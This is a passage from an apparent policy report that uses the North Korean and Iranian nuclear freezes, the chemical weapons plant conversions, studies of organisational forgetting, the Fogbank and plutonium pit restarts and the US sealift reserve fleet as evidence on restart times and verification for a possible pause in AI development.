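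The reactor restarted around 26 February 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Restarts Reactor*. That was about 11 weeks after the letter and roughly two months after the promise to the inspectors, close to North Korea's own estimate. With no inspectors left in the country, US intelligence learned of the restart from the reactor's heat, CNN (2003) reported.

The spent fuel rods were a more urgent danger than the reactor, because they already contained enough plutonium for several bombs, while the reactor needed about a year to make enough for one. North Korea said it had extracted all of that plutonium by the end of June 2003. Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, visited in January 2004 and told the Senate that he could not confirm the extraction, but that the rods were gone and the plant's staff had answered his technical questions very competently (Senate Foreign Relations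 Committee, *North Korea*, 2004).

Hecker also saw facilities that had deteriorated during the freeze. The North Koreans said the larger reactor at Yongbyon had been within a year of completion in 1994. After eight years without work, its concrete had cracked and its steel had corroded. Part of the fuel plant had decayed so badly that the North Koreans had abandoned the building. The same freeze therefore left some facilities two months from operation and ruined others. Maintenance probably explains much of the difference, along with the larger reactor being unfinished.

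### Disabling Yongbyon, and repairing it

North Korea shut down Yongbyon again in July 2007, after its first nuclear test, as part of an agreement with the United States and four other countries. This time its workers also disabled the plants, under American supervision. *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists 12 steps. Workers cut sections out of the reactor's cooling pipes and tore out the wooden interior of its cooling tower. At the fuel plant they removed furnaces, tanks and lathes. At the reprocessing plant they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the motors that moved and sheared the fuel rods.

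The aim was to make a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". North Korea stored all the equipment it removed, and Hecker called this a hedge in case the agreement failed. In February 2008, with only part of the fuel out of the reactor, he estimated that restarting everything would take 6 to 12 months. Unloading the rest and disabling or selling the spare fresh fuel would raise this to 12 to 18 months.

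Negotiators can finely adjust a restart time, as the options for North Korea's spare fuel rods show. Bending the rods would have added several months, because workers would have had to recast and machine them again. Selling them would have added about a year. North Korea agreed to neither while it waited for concessions. It also slowed the unloading of the reactor from 80 rods a day to 30, to let the other governments catch up on their promises. A slide presentation on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022) gives a later rate of 15 a day.

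The agreement with North Korea also allowed no maintenance, at least in practice. Yongbyon officials told Hecker that after long enough without it, they could not restart at all. USIP, a US government-funded institute, had noted that at least one party to the talks wanted to stop maintenance, and considered this important because North Korea had restarted so fast in 2003. If the aim is to end a programme permanently, banning maintenance is an easy way to make the restart time longer each month. In a pause that is meant to end, the same ban would gradually erode the promised ability to resume.

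North Korea blew up the cooling tower in June 2008 but began to reverse the disabling that autumn. Arms Control Today's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* quotes the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, as saying the reprocessing plant could run again within weeks or a "very few months". Hecker thought it would take about a month once workers had put the equipment back. They had disabled that plant the least, partly because it still held dangerous waste that needed treatment. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

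### Iran's stored centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep part of its programme running. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from the rest. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, power reactors typically use 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the deal cut Iran's first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s, from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100 and allowed 5,060 of those to enrich uranium.

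The nuclear deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges rather than destroy them. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that Iran moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m machines into storage at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one. Iran did have to disable some other equipment. It had to remove the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, and make the core unusable. It also had to take the rotors out of one group of centrifuges and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

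Officials judged these limits by their effect on breakout time, here the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. The calculation uses separative work units (SWU), which measure how much sorting of isotopes a centrifuge does:

breakout time in years = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), and that an IR-1 centrifuge does 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU each, the 5,060 machines would have a breakout time of 5,000 ÷ 5,060, or 0.99 years. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also gives one year for 5,060 machines, and 6.8 months for the 9,000 that Iran was running in October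 2015.

The starting material matters even more than the number of machines. A stock of partly enriched uranium is stored work, much as a checkpoint is stored training. The deal therefore also capped the stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. The standard formula for separative work gives roughly these results, with 1 SWU a year for an IR-1 and 4 for an IR-2m:

| Centrifuges | Starting material | SWU needed | Breakout time |
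|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1 | Natural uranium | 5,000 | 6.7 months |
| 5,060 IR-1 | Natural uranium | 5,000 | 11.9 months |
| 5,060 IR-1 | 300 kg of 3.67% gas, then natural uranium | 4,100 | 10 months |
| 10,000 IR-1 | Ample 3.67% gas | 1,200 | 1.4 months |
| 1,000 IR-2m | Ample 60% uranium | 70 | 6 days |

The permitted 300 kg would supply only about a quarter of the material for a bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium. If each IR-1 did only 0.75 SWU a year, this would have taken 13 months instead of 10. The official figure of one year lies between the two, and Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates more than a year. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* judged it unlikely that Iran had hidden how well its machines worked, because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had little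 reason to run them slowly.

Before the deal, Iran had plenty of uranium enriched to 3.67% and more than 10,000 centrifuges running, so its breakout time was usually estimated at two to three months. JINSA (2022), an advocacy group that opposed the deal, argues that a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond effectively.

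### After 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them step by step. It brought IR-2m centrifuges back into use, each with three to five times the output of an IR-1, according to the Washington Institute. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, and in 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

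JINSA warned in 2015 that storing the excess equipment would make it easier for Iran to rebuild its capacity, and called for all of it to be permanently destroyed. The return of the IR-2ms supports this. But Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium did more to shorten the breakout time than the stored machines did. Starting from 60% uranium cuts the work needed for one bomb by a factor of about 70, and no realistic number of extra centrifuges could make up for a difference that large. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that with the stock held at 300 kg, Iran would have needed 13 times as many IR-1s to break out in four weeks. Destroying the surplus would have delayed Iran, but Iran could still have built new and better machines, as it later did.

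Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Shortly before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, and at the end of 2025 they still could not say where all of that uranium was. The old breakout formula became much less useful because inspectors no longer had reliable numbers for the uranium stock or the working centrifuges. The UN restored its sanctions in September 2025, though Iran rejected the move, and the deal's end date passed in October, so as of 2026 its limits no longer bind Iran.

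### Why chemical weapons plants had to go

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons permanently, so its members had no reason to keep production plants ready, and an idle nerve gas factory would have worried their neighbours. The convention gave members ten years to destroy these plants, but allowed them to convert some to peaceful use with the other members' approval.

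Until then each plant had to stay closed. Owners disconnected the production equipment, fitted metal plates that blocked the pipes, and cut off road and rail access for heavy transport. They could do maintenance only for safety and could not replace process equipment. OPCW inspectors placed seals and could inspect each plant up to four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice. They chose which plants to visit so that the timing was hard to predict.

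Some owners temporarily used a former weapons plant to destroy old weapons. The convention requires that reactivating such a plant for production take at least as long as reactivating one that is closed and under maintenance. This sets a minimum restart time, although it is defined by this comparison and not by a number of days.

To convert a plant permanently, the owner had to submit a plan explaining how it would prevent "standby" production capability. It then had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have. The converted plant could not handle the most dangerous listed chemicals. For ten years inspectors could enter at any time, look at every area and machine, and take samples. Article V of the convention, as reproduced by Lewik, requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than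 any other comparable civilian plant.

By the end of 2018 the owners had destroyed 74 of the 97 declared plants and converted the other 23, according to the United Nations. This is the best record of the three cases, though it covers only plants that states declared. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, OPCW inspectors spent years finding gaps in its declaration. Compliance with the convention was also easier to check than a pause would be, since nobody expected to use the plants again.

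If one country had destroyed its chemical weapons plants faster than another, the slower one would have held a temporary advantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore measured, in tonnes, each country's capacity to produce the most dangerous agents, and required countries to destroy that capacity in stages so that the levels evened out. An AI pause would have the same problem, and its parties could likewise reduce or seal compute in matching stages.

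### What inspectors cannot see

Specialists call a disarmament measure irreversible if undoing it would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the principle of irreversibility in 2000 and again in 2010 without defining it. Much of the literature treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, because a state that has made a weapon once can usually learn to do so again. The time this takes varies, and so does how much of it others would notice. Schelling's schedule of how many weapons a disarmed country could build, and by when, expresses the same idea.

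An AI pause that is meant to end needs a minimum restart time for anyone who cheats and a maximum restart time for an authorised resumption. Inspectors could estimate both from the state of the equipment, as Hecker did at Yongbyon, but they would find it much harder to account for people and designs.

When Hecker visited in 2004, North Korean officials said that about 1,000 scientists and technicians lived and worked at Yongbyon. No inspector had been checking whether these staff stayed in practice during the freeze. They still restarted the reactor on schedule and said they had corrected some of its old faults. CISAC's *Hecker shares findings from North Korea trip* reports that during the 2008 talks the two sides discussed retraining them for civilian work. North Korea put this off until a later stage that never came, but it handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records. Such records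 can help inspectors work out how much plutonium a plant made, but they reveal little about what its engineers can still do.

The uranium programme was even harder to check. In January 2004 a North Korean vice foreign minister told the American visitors that his country had no enrichment programme, no facilities for one and no scientists trained for it. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* describes how, in November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a newly finished plant with 2,000 centrifuges. It stood on the fuel plant site, where inspectors had worked until April 2009. Engineers could hardly have designed, made and installed the centrifuges in 19 months without earlier work somewhere else. Inspectors with access only to declared sites could not have found that work.

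The Iran deal instead let Iranian engineers keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges under inspection, so they stayed in practice and the IAEA could see roughly how far they had got. Inspectors were also to track rotors and other key parts for 20 years, because Iran could use them to build new machines. This left the engineers fewer ways to use their knowledge in secret, although inspectors couldn't measure the knowledge itself. An AI agreement that permitted small experiments would give inspectors a similar view of the engineers' work, but it would also let that work advance.

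The two promises in a pause therefore need different evidence. Seals and cameras can show that a known data centre has stopped training. Showing that its owner could restart would require inspectors to watch staff carry out a rehearsal like the one Hannah proposed for nuclear testing.

### Did inspection fail?

An agreement can fail because nobody notices a violation, because nobody responds to it effectively, or because a party openly leaves. Only the first is a failure of inspection. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and by 2023 Iran was within weeks of having the material for one, but these outcomes alone don't show that inspecting a reversible halt doesn't work.

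Inspectors detected the end of the freeze at Yongbyon's nuclear plants, but the international response failed. They reported the first broken seals on the day they found them, two months before the reactor restarted. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003, and the Council passed it to a group of experts, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN*. Russia called the referral premature, while China and South Korea wanted talks. On 9 April, six weeks after the restart, the Council expressed its "concern", according to IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

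Inspectors failed to detect the uranium programme, though American intelligence found signs of it. Stopping the oil shipments as a penalty for the hidden programme left North Korea with less to gain from keeping the plutonium freeze, and so helped to end the halt that inspectors could verify.

Iran's case fits neither description well. The United States left the deal while Iran was keeping to its main limits, and inspectors reported Iran's later breaches as they happened, so better monitoring would not have kept either government in the deal.

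The Yongbyon freeze still limited North Korea's plutonium production. The reactor could make about 6 kg a year, so eight idle years kept North Korea from producing up to 48 kg, enough for roughly eight bombs, and neither of the larger reactors ever ran. Defenders of the Agreed Framework had argued from the start that if North Korea backed out early, it would have gained little beyond some fuel oil. They were right about the reactors, but they underestimated the risk from the spent fuel, which stayed in the country and gave North Korea a quick supply of plutonium as soon as the inspectors left.

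The critics have a point about designs that rely on warning time. By JINSA's standard of two months, the 11 weeks between North Korea's letter and the restart should have been long enough for a response, but governments spent them disagreeing about what to do.

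## How fast do organisations lose an ability they stop using?

After eight years of the Yongbyon freeze, visitors could see cracked concrete, but nobody had measured how much skill the engineers had lost. Economists have measured such losses elsewhere, mostly in factories whose output fell. They use the term organisational forgetting for the loss of productive skill when an organisation's output falls or stops. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* explains that if this loss is large, the damage from a recession could outlast the recession. The best-known estimates range from zero to 25% a month. They come from shipyards and an aircraft plant, so they are at best a rough guide to a research organisation.

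### A learning curve with forgetting

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience. In the standard formula, the hours needed for one unit are

h = a × E^(−b)

E is accumulated experience, a is the number of hours the first unit takes, and b sets how quickly the hours fall as experience grows. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours by 20%, b is 0.32. In the simplest version, E is the number of units the factory has ever made. That number never falls, so a factory that reopened after ten years would work as well as on the day it closed.

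To allow for forgetting, economists update E every month:

E next month = λ × E this month + units made this month

λ is the share of experience that survives the month, so a factory with a λ of 0.96 forgets 4% a month. Nobody can observe E directly. Researchers look for the λ that best fits the records of output and labour. If the hours per unit rise after a slack period and nothing else explains the rise, they conclude that λ is below 1.

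When production stops completely, the share of experience left after n months is λⁿ.

| Monthly loss | Left after 6 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 3% | Almost nothing | 2.4 months |
| 15% | 38% | 14% | Under 0.1% | 4.3 months |
| 6% | 69% | 48% | 2% | 11 months |
| 4% | 78% | 61% | 9% | 17 months |
| 3% | 83% | 69% | 16% | 23 months |

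Performance falls more slowly than experience. If b is 0.32 and a factory loses 4% of its experience a month, its next unit will take 17% more hours after a one-year stop and 2.2 times as many after a five-year stop. If it loses 25% a month, a one-year stop would triple the hours.

The formula also implies that keeping a little work going helps only modestly. Suppose a factory cuts its output to a tenth for five years after a long period of steady production. If it loses 4% of its experience a month, it keeps 18%, against 9% if it had stopped, and needs 1.7 times the original hours instead of 2.2 times. However, the formula treats every unit as equally instructive, so a rehearsal that exercises the rarest skills might preserve much more than its share of output suggests.

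### Ships and airliners

The highest estimate comes from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built during the Second World War. They suit this kind of study because many yards built nearly the same ship at different times and speeds. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used the yards' monthly records to estimate how much of their experience lasted. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a passage in which the physicist César Hidalgo gives their estimate as a loss of about 15% to 25% a month. At 25% a month, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its experience left after a year.

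Peter Thompson then went back to the original records in the US National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he found that estimates of how fast the yards learned change when they account for the yards' investment in equipment, and that part of the measured productivity gain came with a fall in quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), he estimated rates of forgetting much lower than the earlier estimates, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

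Hidalgo gives Thompson's result as 3% to 6% a month and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. This holds only at the top of the range, since a yard losing 3% a month would still have 69% after a year. Hidalgo also omits Thompson's conclusion that there may have been no forgetting. The Liberty ships are still the standard example of rapid forgetting, but they are no longer good evidence for it.

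The better evidence comes from economist Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them before ending production in the 1980s. Benkard had data on the labour hours needed to build individual aircraft. The hours fell steeply at first, as a learning curve predicts, but rose again when falling orders reduced output in the mid-1970s. A learning curve without forgetting can't produce such a rise. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, so 61% would remain after a year without production.

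### Why the estimates differ

Each unit can take more hours of labour after a slack period because skilled people have left, the product has changed, or the people who stayed are out of practice. Only the last is forgetting in the ordinary sense, but a researcher who knows only total labour and output will count all three as forgetting.

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested whether hiring and departures explained the losses in the shipyards and found no significant effect, but Benkard regarded layoffs as a likely cause at Lockheed. A government or company that wants to stay able to restart can pay staff to stay if skill is lost when people leave. This achieves little if skill is lost through disuse, unless the staff also have something to practise on.

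A change of product can look like forgetting, because a yard that switches to another type of ship will need more hours for a while even if nobody has forgotten anything. Thompson's archival data let him control for the mix of ships, which may be part of why his rates are so much lower. Lockheed also changed its product, introducing a shorter, longer-range TriStar in the late 1970s. Benkard allowed for experience with the original model carrying over only partly to the new one, and still found forgetting. This makes the 4% more credible than the early shipyard figures.

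A change in quality can also look like forgetting to an economist who doesn't know about it. If a yard lowers its standards to build quickly and later restores them, the hours per ship rise. Thompson's finding about quality makes this a real possibility for the Liberty ships.

None of these rates transfers directly to research. The formula requires many nearly identical units and a count of the hours each took, whereas laboratories try to make something new each time. Researchers write more down than welders do, and a program still runs after its author has left, so research organisations might forget more slowly. But researchers also rely on judgement formed from a few large experiments, so they get less repetition and leave more of what they know unwritten. AI researchers' skills also lose value as methods change, even if they keep working. A rate of 4% a month is therefore useful for working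 out how much ability an organisation could lose during a pause, but not for forecasting the loss.

Some organisations have found that they could not make a product at all until they had relearned how. The formula in the shipyard and aircraft studies also excludes this possibility, because it assumes that a factory that has forgotten nearly everything can still build the product with more labour.

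### Can people uninvent a weapon?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully record, such as how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on such knowledge to a surprising degree (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). They dispute the usual view that the bomb cannot be uninvented because its physics is public and preserved in libraries, since libraries preserve only explicit knowledge. On their account, if nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die without successors. Later engineers could still make a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it rather than copy earlier work.

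Their first evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, firing dozens of detonators at almost the same instant, and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

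MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One said that the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. So they relied on judgement to decide which results to believe and which small defects mattered. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

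New designers learned by working beside experienced ones. According to the interviewees, a physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. There were few experienced designers to learn from. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976, and another counted about 70. Production workers also relied on skilled judgement. In one process for bonding metal parts, no instrument was as good as the human eye at detecting when a surface was clean.

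Early attempts to copy the American atomic bomb support the same conclusion. The Soviet team set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb using a detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs. This still took four years, slightly longer than the original. The project's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. It still needed five years and more than 1,000 people on the weapons work, and the bomb it tested was somewhat different.

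These delays had causes other than missing skill. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry, and Britain was short of money, plutonium and staff that other departments wouldn't release. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge much of this. They also acknowledge that each new nuclear power's first test seems to have worked, which fits their theory poorly, and they warn that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban. American designers had spent their careers on compact weapons, which have little margin for error compared with simpler bombs.

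An experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is the most direct challenge to this idea. In the 1960s, the laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources, and they succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. This weakens the claim that designing a basic bomb takes years of working beside an expert. But they produced only a design, and both Los Alamos and the Soviet team had found that building the weapon was most of the difficulty.

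MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone developing nuclear weapons again would be helped by knowing that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. They could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives, and might find a simpler route. A paused AI developer would have even more help, because it would still have the finished model, while a bomb design still has to be built.

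Later work has focused less on individual skill. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, and asks how a state could dismantle all of it. On this view, experts who stay in practice may still be unable to restart if their suppliers and institutions have gone. The American laboratories are counting on substitutes for real tests to preserve skill. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes them using simulated tests to train a new generation to look after devices it can't explode.

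### Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped and later dismantled the facilities apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had few records of the process, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

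NNSA knew that this was one of the programme's biggest risks, and its plan was sensible. It would open a new factory two years early to leave time for relearning, use the pilot plant for trials in the meantime, and develop an easier substitute in case the trials failed. It then failed to carry out any of these properly:

- **The factory** was the first new one at Y-12 in 30 years. The contractor underestimated the preparations, and a dispute over safety rules delayed the start by about a year. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle it.
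- **The pilot plant** ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004 and quickly showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material.
- **The substitute** seemed unnecessary in 2000, because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. NNSA didn't pursue a substitute until 2007.

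In March 2007 the final batches were found to be faulty. NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but it failed to meet the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. Fogbank cost an extra $69 million. Fixing production took $22 million and developing the substitute took $23 million. The remaining $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year with its technicians in practice, and is one of the few published figures for the cost of readiness.

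Accounts differ on how much of this was due to forgetting. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. But it conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the process harder to recreate, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Another article from the Center argued that poor planning and incompetent management did at least as much damage as the shortage of trained people. GAO's account supports this, because the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's, so NNSA might have met its date if it had had the full two years for practice.

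Even on that reading, NNSA expected to take two years to relearn a process it had once run routinely, and it took about two and a half. Los Alamos later explained part of the trouble in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The old raw material had contained an impurity that the process depended on, and modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so careful record-keeping or paying staff to stay wouldn't have helped. Only unbroken production from the same ingredients would have preserved the process.

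### Plutonium pits

Production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads' first stages, was interrupted for much longer. Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, could make more than 1,000 pits a year. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, production stopped later that year, and the plant never made another pit for the stockpile. Los Alamos, which had always made small numbers for experiments, eventually took over. It made about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, and then production stopped again.

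Congress has since ordered a return to large-scale production, with at least 10 pits in 2024, 30 in 2026 and 80 a year from 2030. In October 2024, 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, NNSA announced that Los Alamos had made the new programme's first pit fit for the stockpile. NNSA has also said it will miss the 2030 target. GAO reported in January 2023 that NNSA had neither a full schedule nor a full cost estimate for restoring production. Using budget documents, GAO estimated that the work would likely cost at least $18 billion to $24 billion.

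Those 35 years reflect more than the time needed to relearn a skill. After the Cold War the country had far more pits than it needed, and governments repeatedly started and dropped plans for a new factory. Most of the money is going into buildings that can handle plutonium under modern safety rules. The case still shows how long a restart can take when nobody is in a hurry. More than 115,000 people worked in the weapons complex at the end of the 1980s, against about 62,000 in fiscal 2023, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). For fiscal 2026 NNSA requested $7.3 billion to modernise production of all kinds, 35% more than the year before. A country that saves money by letting an ability lapse may pay much more to get it back, although in this case the savings lasted for decades and may have been worth it.

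### The order in which institutions decay

People who worry about lost capabilities often say that the best people typically leave first, then recruitment stops, suppliers close, money moves to other projects, and finally leaders can no longer tell how unready they are. The evidence for the individual steps varies, and none of the cases confirms the order.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
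| The best people leave first | Experts left Fogbank, but nobody compared those who left early with those who left late | Inferred |
| Recruitment stops | Staff numbers roughly halved; designers take up to ten years to train | Total staff measured, effect on skill inferred |
| Suppliers close | NNSA no longer made a plastic it needed for the B61 bomb | Documented in single cases |
| Budgets shift | NNSA took money from the Fogbank pilot plant | Documented in single cases |
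| Leaders misjudge their readiness | NNSA assumed that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before | Documented in single cases |

The claim that the best people leave first is plausible because they have the most offers from elsewhere. But the most devoted specialists may be the last to give up a field, as the retired testers who still advise Los Alamos suggest. A company planning for a pause could find out which is true by recording who leaves and when. None of these organisations seems to have done this.

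An organisation that stops recruiting loses expertise slowly, but the loss is hard to reverse. Suppose that 7% of a laboratory's experienced designers leave each year and that a new designer needs ten years of training. Even if the laboratory starts hiring immediately, more than half of the original designers will have left by the time the first recruits are fully trained. If it waits ten years to start, fewer than a quarter will remain to teach the recruits at the end of their training. The laboratory would seem healthy for most of that time because it would still have some experts for every question that came up.

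A supplier's closure is less of a problem for an owner with a stock of old parts. When NNSA refurbished the B61, it spent $11 million on a replacement for the missing plastic but could not make one that kept its shape. It solved the problem because the military relaxed a requirement dating from the 1960s and because NNSA could salvage the original plastic from bombs it was taking apart. The government had also cut the number of B61s to be refurbished by about two-thirds, which helped.

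In the Fogbank case, the steps came in a different order from the usual story. Production ended first, and the experts left over the following years. The leaders were already overconfident in 2000, three years before the money was moved, and this was partly why they dropped the substitute. On the customer's side, too, GAO found that the Air Force officer responsible for overseeing the B61 work lacked the technical and managerial expertise for it and did not alert the Air Force to serious concerns about the tests.

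Misjudgement by leaders is the most dangerous step because it hides the others. Leaders who don't realise their organisation has lost its experts won't hire, train or allow extra time, and will promise a restart time it can't meet. NNSA had been warned about this. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, found that the assumption that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong, and recommended demonstrating each process early and often.

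## How do other fields keep idle capacity ready, and does it work?

Many organisations outside the weapons laboratories must preserve an ability they hope not to need. Armed forces keep cargo ships for wartime, electricity companies maintain idle reactors, and health departments pay vaccine plants to stay ready for a pandemic. They mostly combine six methods.

| Method | What the money buys | What someone checks | What tends to go wrong |
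|---|---|---|---|
| Standby contract | The right to use capacity within a stated time | Usually paperwork | The owner gets paid whether or not the capacity works |
| Small running activity | Working equipment and staff in practice | Its output | It exercises only some of the skills |
| Rotating staff through exercises | Hours of practice | Performance in the exercise | Planners count the same people for two jobs |
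| Licences and simulators | Trained people | Tests and hours on shift | Simulators leave out the faults of old equipment |
| Stored equipment | Machines and spare parts | Inventories and inspections | Machines age and suppliers close |
| Unannounced tests | Evidence of readiness | Time to start, then performance | The test is too small or too short |

### Ships that must sail within five days

The United States keeps several dozen cargo ships in port to carry tanks and other heavy equipment overseas at the start of a war. Most belong to the Ready Reserve Force, which the Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, runs through private contractors. A ship on five-day notice has a small maintenance crew, and the contractor has to find the rest of the crew once the order comes. The department has signed ten-year contracts worth $6.2 billion to maintain, crew and activate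 51 of these ships, or about $12 million per ship a year.

GAO's *Ready Reserve Force* (1994) found that 75% of the reserve ships missed their deadlines in the Gulf War of 1990–91, mainly because they were in poor condition or lacked crews. Readiness had improved by 1994. That year Transportation Command, which moves US forces, began the Turbo Activation drills, which usually order a few ships to sea without notice, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. In 2003 the fleet sent 40 ships to the war in Iraq. MarineLink's *RRF Ship Completes Readiness Activation Exercise* (2003) reported that the Maritime Administration put their operational reliability at 98%. That figure comes from the agency in charge of the ships and seems to describe how they ran once in service, so it may be weak evidence of how many started on time.

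By 2019, two ships that were supposed to be ready in five days had taken 60 and 131 days, according to the maritime historian Mercogliano (2019) in *Ready or Not, Here Comes the Ready Reserve Force!* For an exercise that year, Transportation Command ordered 28 ships to sea on 16 September, the fleet's largest single-day activation. It added five more during the exercise, for a total of 33 of the fleet's 61 ships.

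In October, Military Sealift Command, which operated some of the ships, said the test had gone well, especially the crewing, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Sealift Activation Drill Showed Merchant Marine's Strength* (2019). The full results, released in December, showed that 27 of the 33 ships were ready for sea within five days, just above the 80% target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019). But many had problems after leaving port. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* reported that none of the large vehicle carriers completed its speed run. One overheated and could not exceed 16.4 knots, and another had an engine fault too serious for it to cross an ocean.

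Before the test, 63.9% of the fleet counted as ready to receive orders. Transportation Command multiplied this by the share of called ships that were ready in time and by the share that then performed properly:

0.639 × 0.818 × 0.778 = 0.407

This gave a success rate of 40.7%, against a goal of 85%. The fleet's recorded rate was already well below the goal before the test, and the test reduced it by more than a third.

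The calculation is harsh because it counts a ship ready on the sixth day as a failure. Only one of the 33 ships never sailed, so a general who could wait another week would probably have had nearly all of them, though some would have been slow. In other ways the test was too easy. Mercogliano (2021) notes in *Turbo Activation* that the ships loaded no cargo and that crews signed on for a short, fixed period. Sailors could therefore take the work between voyages on other ships, but a long war would need those ships too. Mark Buzby, then head of the Maritime Administration, told Defense News that there were enough mariners for a first activation but that a prolonged effort would suffer.

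### Relying on the contractor's word

Four months after the exercise, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) explained part of the gap between reported and real readiness. The auditors compared inspection records from fiscal 2017 and 2018 with the contractors' reports on 15 ships owned by Military Sealift Command. Inspectors had found serious defects 32 times, and in 28 of those cases the contractor did not file the report that should have marked the ship as unavailable. The command had no procedure for comparing the two sets of documents because it thought the captains were best placed to judge their own ships. One vehicle carrier, the USNS Benavidez, was listed as available for 43 days when the auditors thought it should not have been.

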